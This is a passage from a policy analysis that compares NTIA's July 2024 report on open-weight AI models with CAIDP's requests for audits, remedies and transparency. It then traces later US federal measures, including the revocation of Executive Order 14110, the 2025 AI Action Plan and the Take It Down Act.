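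NTIA gave audits more attention, but largely for a different purpose from CAIDP's. It wanted the government to encourage audits and, where appropriate and within its authority, require them. Here it meant audits of certain closed models, particularly those more capable than the leading open ones, because their abilities gave early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. Such audits could help officials prepare for a dangerous capability, but they would not show why a landlord's adapted open model had rejected a tenant.

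NTIA recalls in an endnote that it had gone further in its March 2024 accountability report, which found strong arguments for mandatory audits of AI systems that pose a high risk to rights or safety, with assessments fitted to how people use each system. That finding is much closer to CAIDP's position. CAIDP had sent comments to that inquiry, but the similarity does not show that they influenced NTIA, since other commenters could have made the same case and NTIA could have reached the same conclusion on its own.

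For open weights, NTIA recommended that the government define which dual-use foundation models should undergo testing before release. It wanted the tests to consider every kind of use, including uses by particular businesses, and the results to be made public as far as possible. It did not specify what result would count as a failure, or whether a developer could release the weights of a model that failed. Without such rules, a developer might still release a model that the tests had publicly shown to be dangerous.

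NTIA also accepted that open weights help outside auditors, as CDT had argued. It called weights, together with data and source code, "a critical piece of any accountability regime". Independent evaluators could check developers' safety claims and hold deployers accountable for the models they choose. But NTIA did not propose how to divide legal liability between a model's developer and the people who later modify or misuse it. It had not directly asked about this in its Request for Comment.

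NTIA's report lists human and civil rights scholars among the legal experts officials should consult, alongside specialists in privacy, free speech, copyright and foreign policy. They would advise on the legal consequences of "intervening or failing to intervene". The words "failing to intervene" are useful to rights advocates because they treat inaction as a decision that also needs a legal justification. But a duty to consult experts gives an injured person no enforceable right. NTIA came closest to offering direct help when it mentioned support for victims of AI-generated harms as one possible measure.

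### CAIDP's requests compared with the recommendations

The comparison uses CAIDP's 2023 requests about AI in general because the text of a 2024 comment was not available. In the table, "set aside" means NTIA considered the matter and declined or postponed it, and "not addressed" means NTIA made no recommendation on it.

| CAIDP's request in 2023 | NTIA's position in July 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
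| Companies should not release unsafe AI products | No restrictions on open weights for now, but the government should be ready to impose them | Set aside |
| Mandatory impact assessments and audits throughout a system's life | Encourage audits, require them for certain closed models where appropriate, and test some open-weight models before release | Partly adopted |
| Mandatory certification | No certification scheme | Not addressed |
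| Transparent and traceable systems | More transparency about how companies develop and deploy models, including later uses | Partly adopted |
| A way for people to contest results | No recommendation | Not addressed |
| Clear legal standards and enforceable remedies | Rely on existing civil rights law and leave wider regulation outside the report's scope | Set aside |
| A comprehensive international treaty | International cooperation and shared norms, with no mention of a treaty | Not addressed |

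NTIA adopted none of these requests in full. It came closest on audits and testing, which are also useful to a government that mainly wants information. It differed most from CAIDP on remedies, which CAIDP considered essential to accountability.

### Whom NTIA cited

NTIA did not mention CAIDP in the body of the report or in any of its 286 endnotes. The Center for AI Policy, which does appear there, is a different organisation with a similar name. NTIA did not cite most of the 332 comments, so the omission does not prove that officials ignored a CAIDP comment, if they received one.

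The report's endnotes cite other organisations on rights. Six endnotes cite the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its partners. One supports a statement about how widespread discrimination is, another supports a passage on transparency and oversight, and the other four concern competition and the power of large technology companies. None quotes the coalition's argument against automatically exempting open systems from basic protections.

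That argument is also missing from NTIA's account of marginal risk. NTIA quoted 17 comments, including those of Meta, Microsoft, CDT and Public Knowledge but not the coalition's, to support its statement that commenters "generally agreed" with the approach. It did cite the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg co-founded before CAIDP, on the danger that political deepfakes pose to democracy.

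### Federal policy after the report

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after NTIA reported. This removed the order's authority for the government to collect safety-test results from the developers of certain dual-use foundation models. NTIA had counted that collection among the steps already taken to gather evidence.

Two other federal measures appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The US AI Safety Institute released a second draft of its guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the draft's expanded advice for companies across the AI supply chain. Because the guidance was voluntary and concerned misuse, it offered no remedy for discrimination. The Commerce Department published an export rule that covered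 the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved federal policy from tolerating open weights to promoting them. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called for a supportive environment for open models. It directed NTIA, which a year earlier had declined to recommend simply promoting openness, to bring together companies and others to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan kept some monitoring by calling for federal evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. It gave less attention to the rights concerns in NTIA's work, and recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

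The federal Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies regardless of the model's size or whether its weights are open, so it covers images made with the small generators that NTIA's threshold excluded. It does not regulate model weights, which is consistent with NTIA's view that the most effective way to reduce a risk is often downstream of the weights.

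It is unconfirmed whether, by late 2026, any federal agency was keeping the portfolio of risks and thresholds that NTIA proposed, or whether any federal rule restricted the release of open weights.
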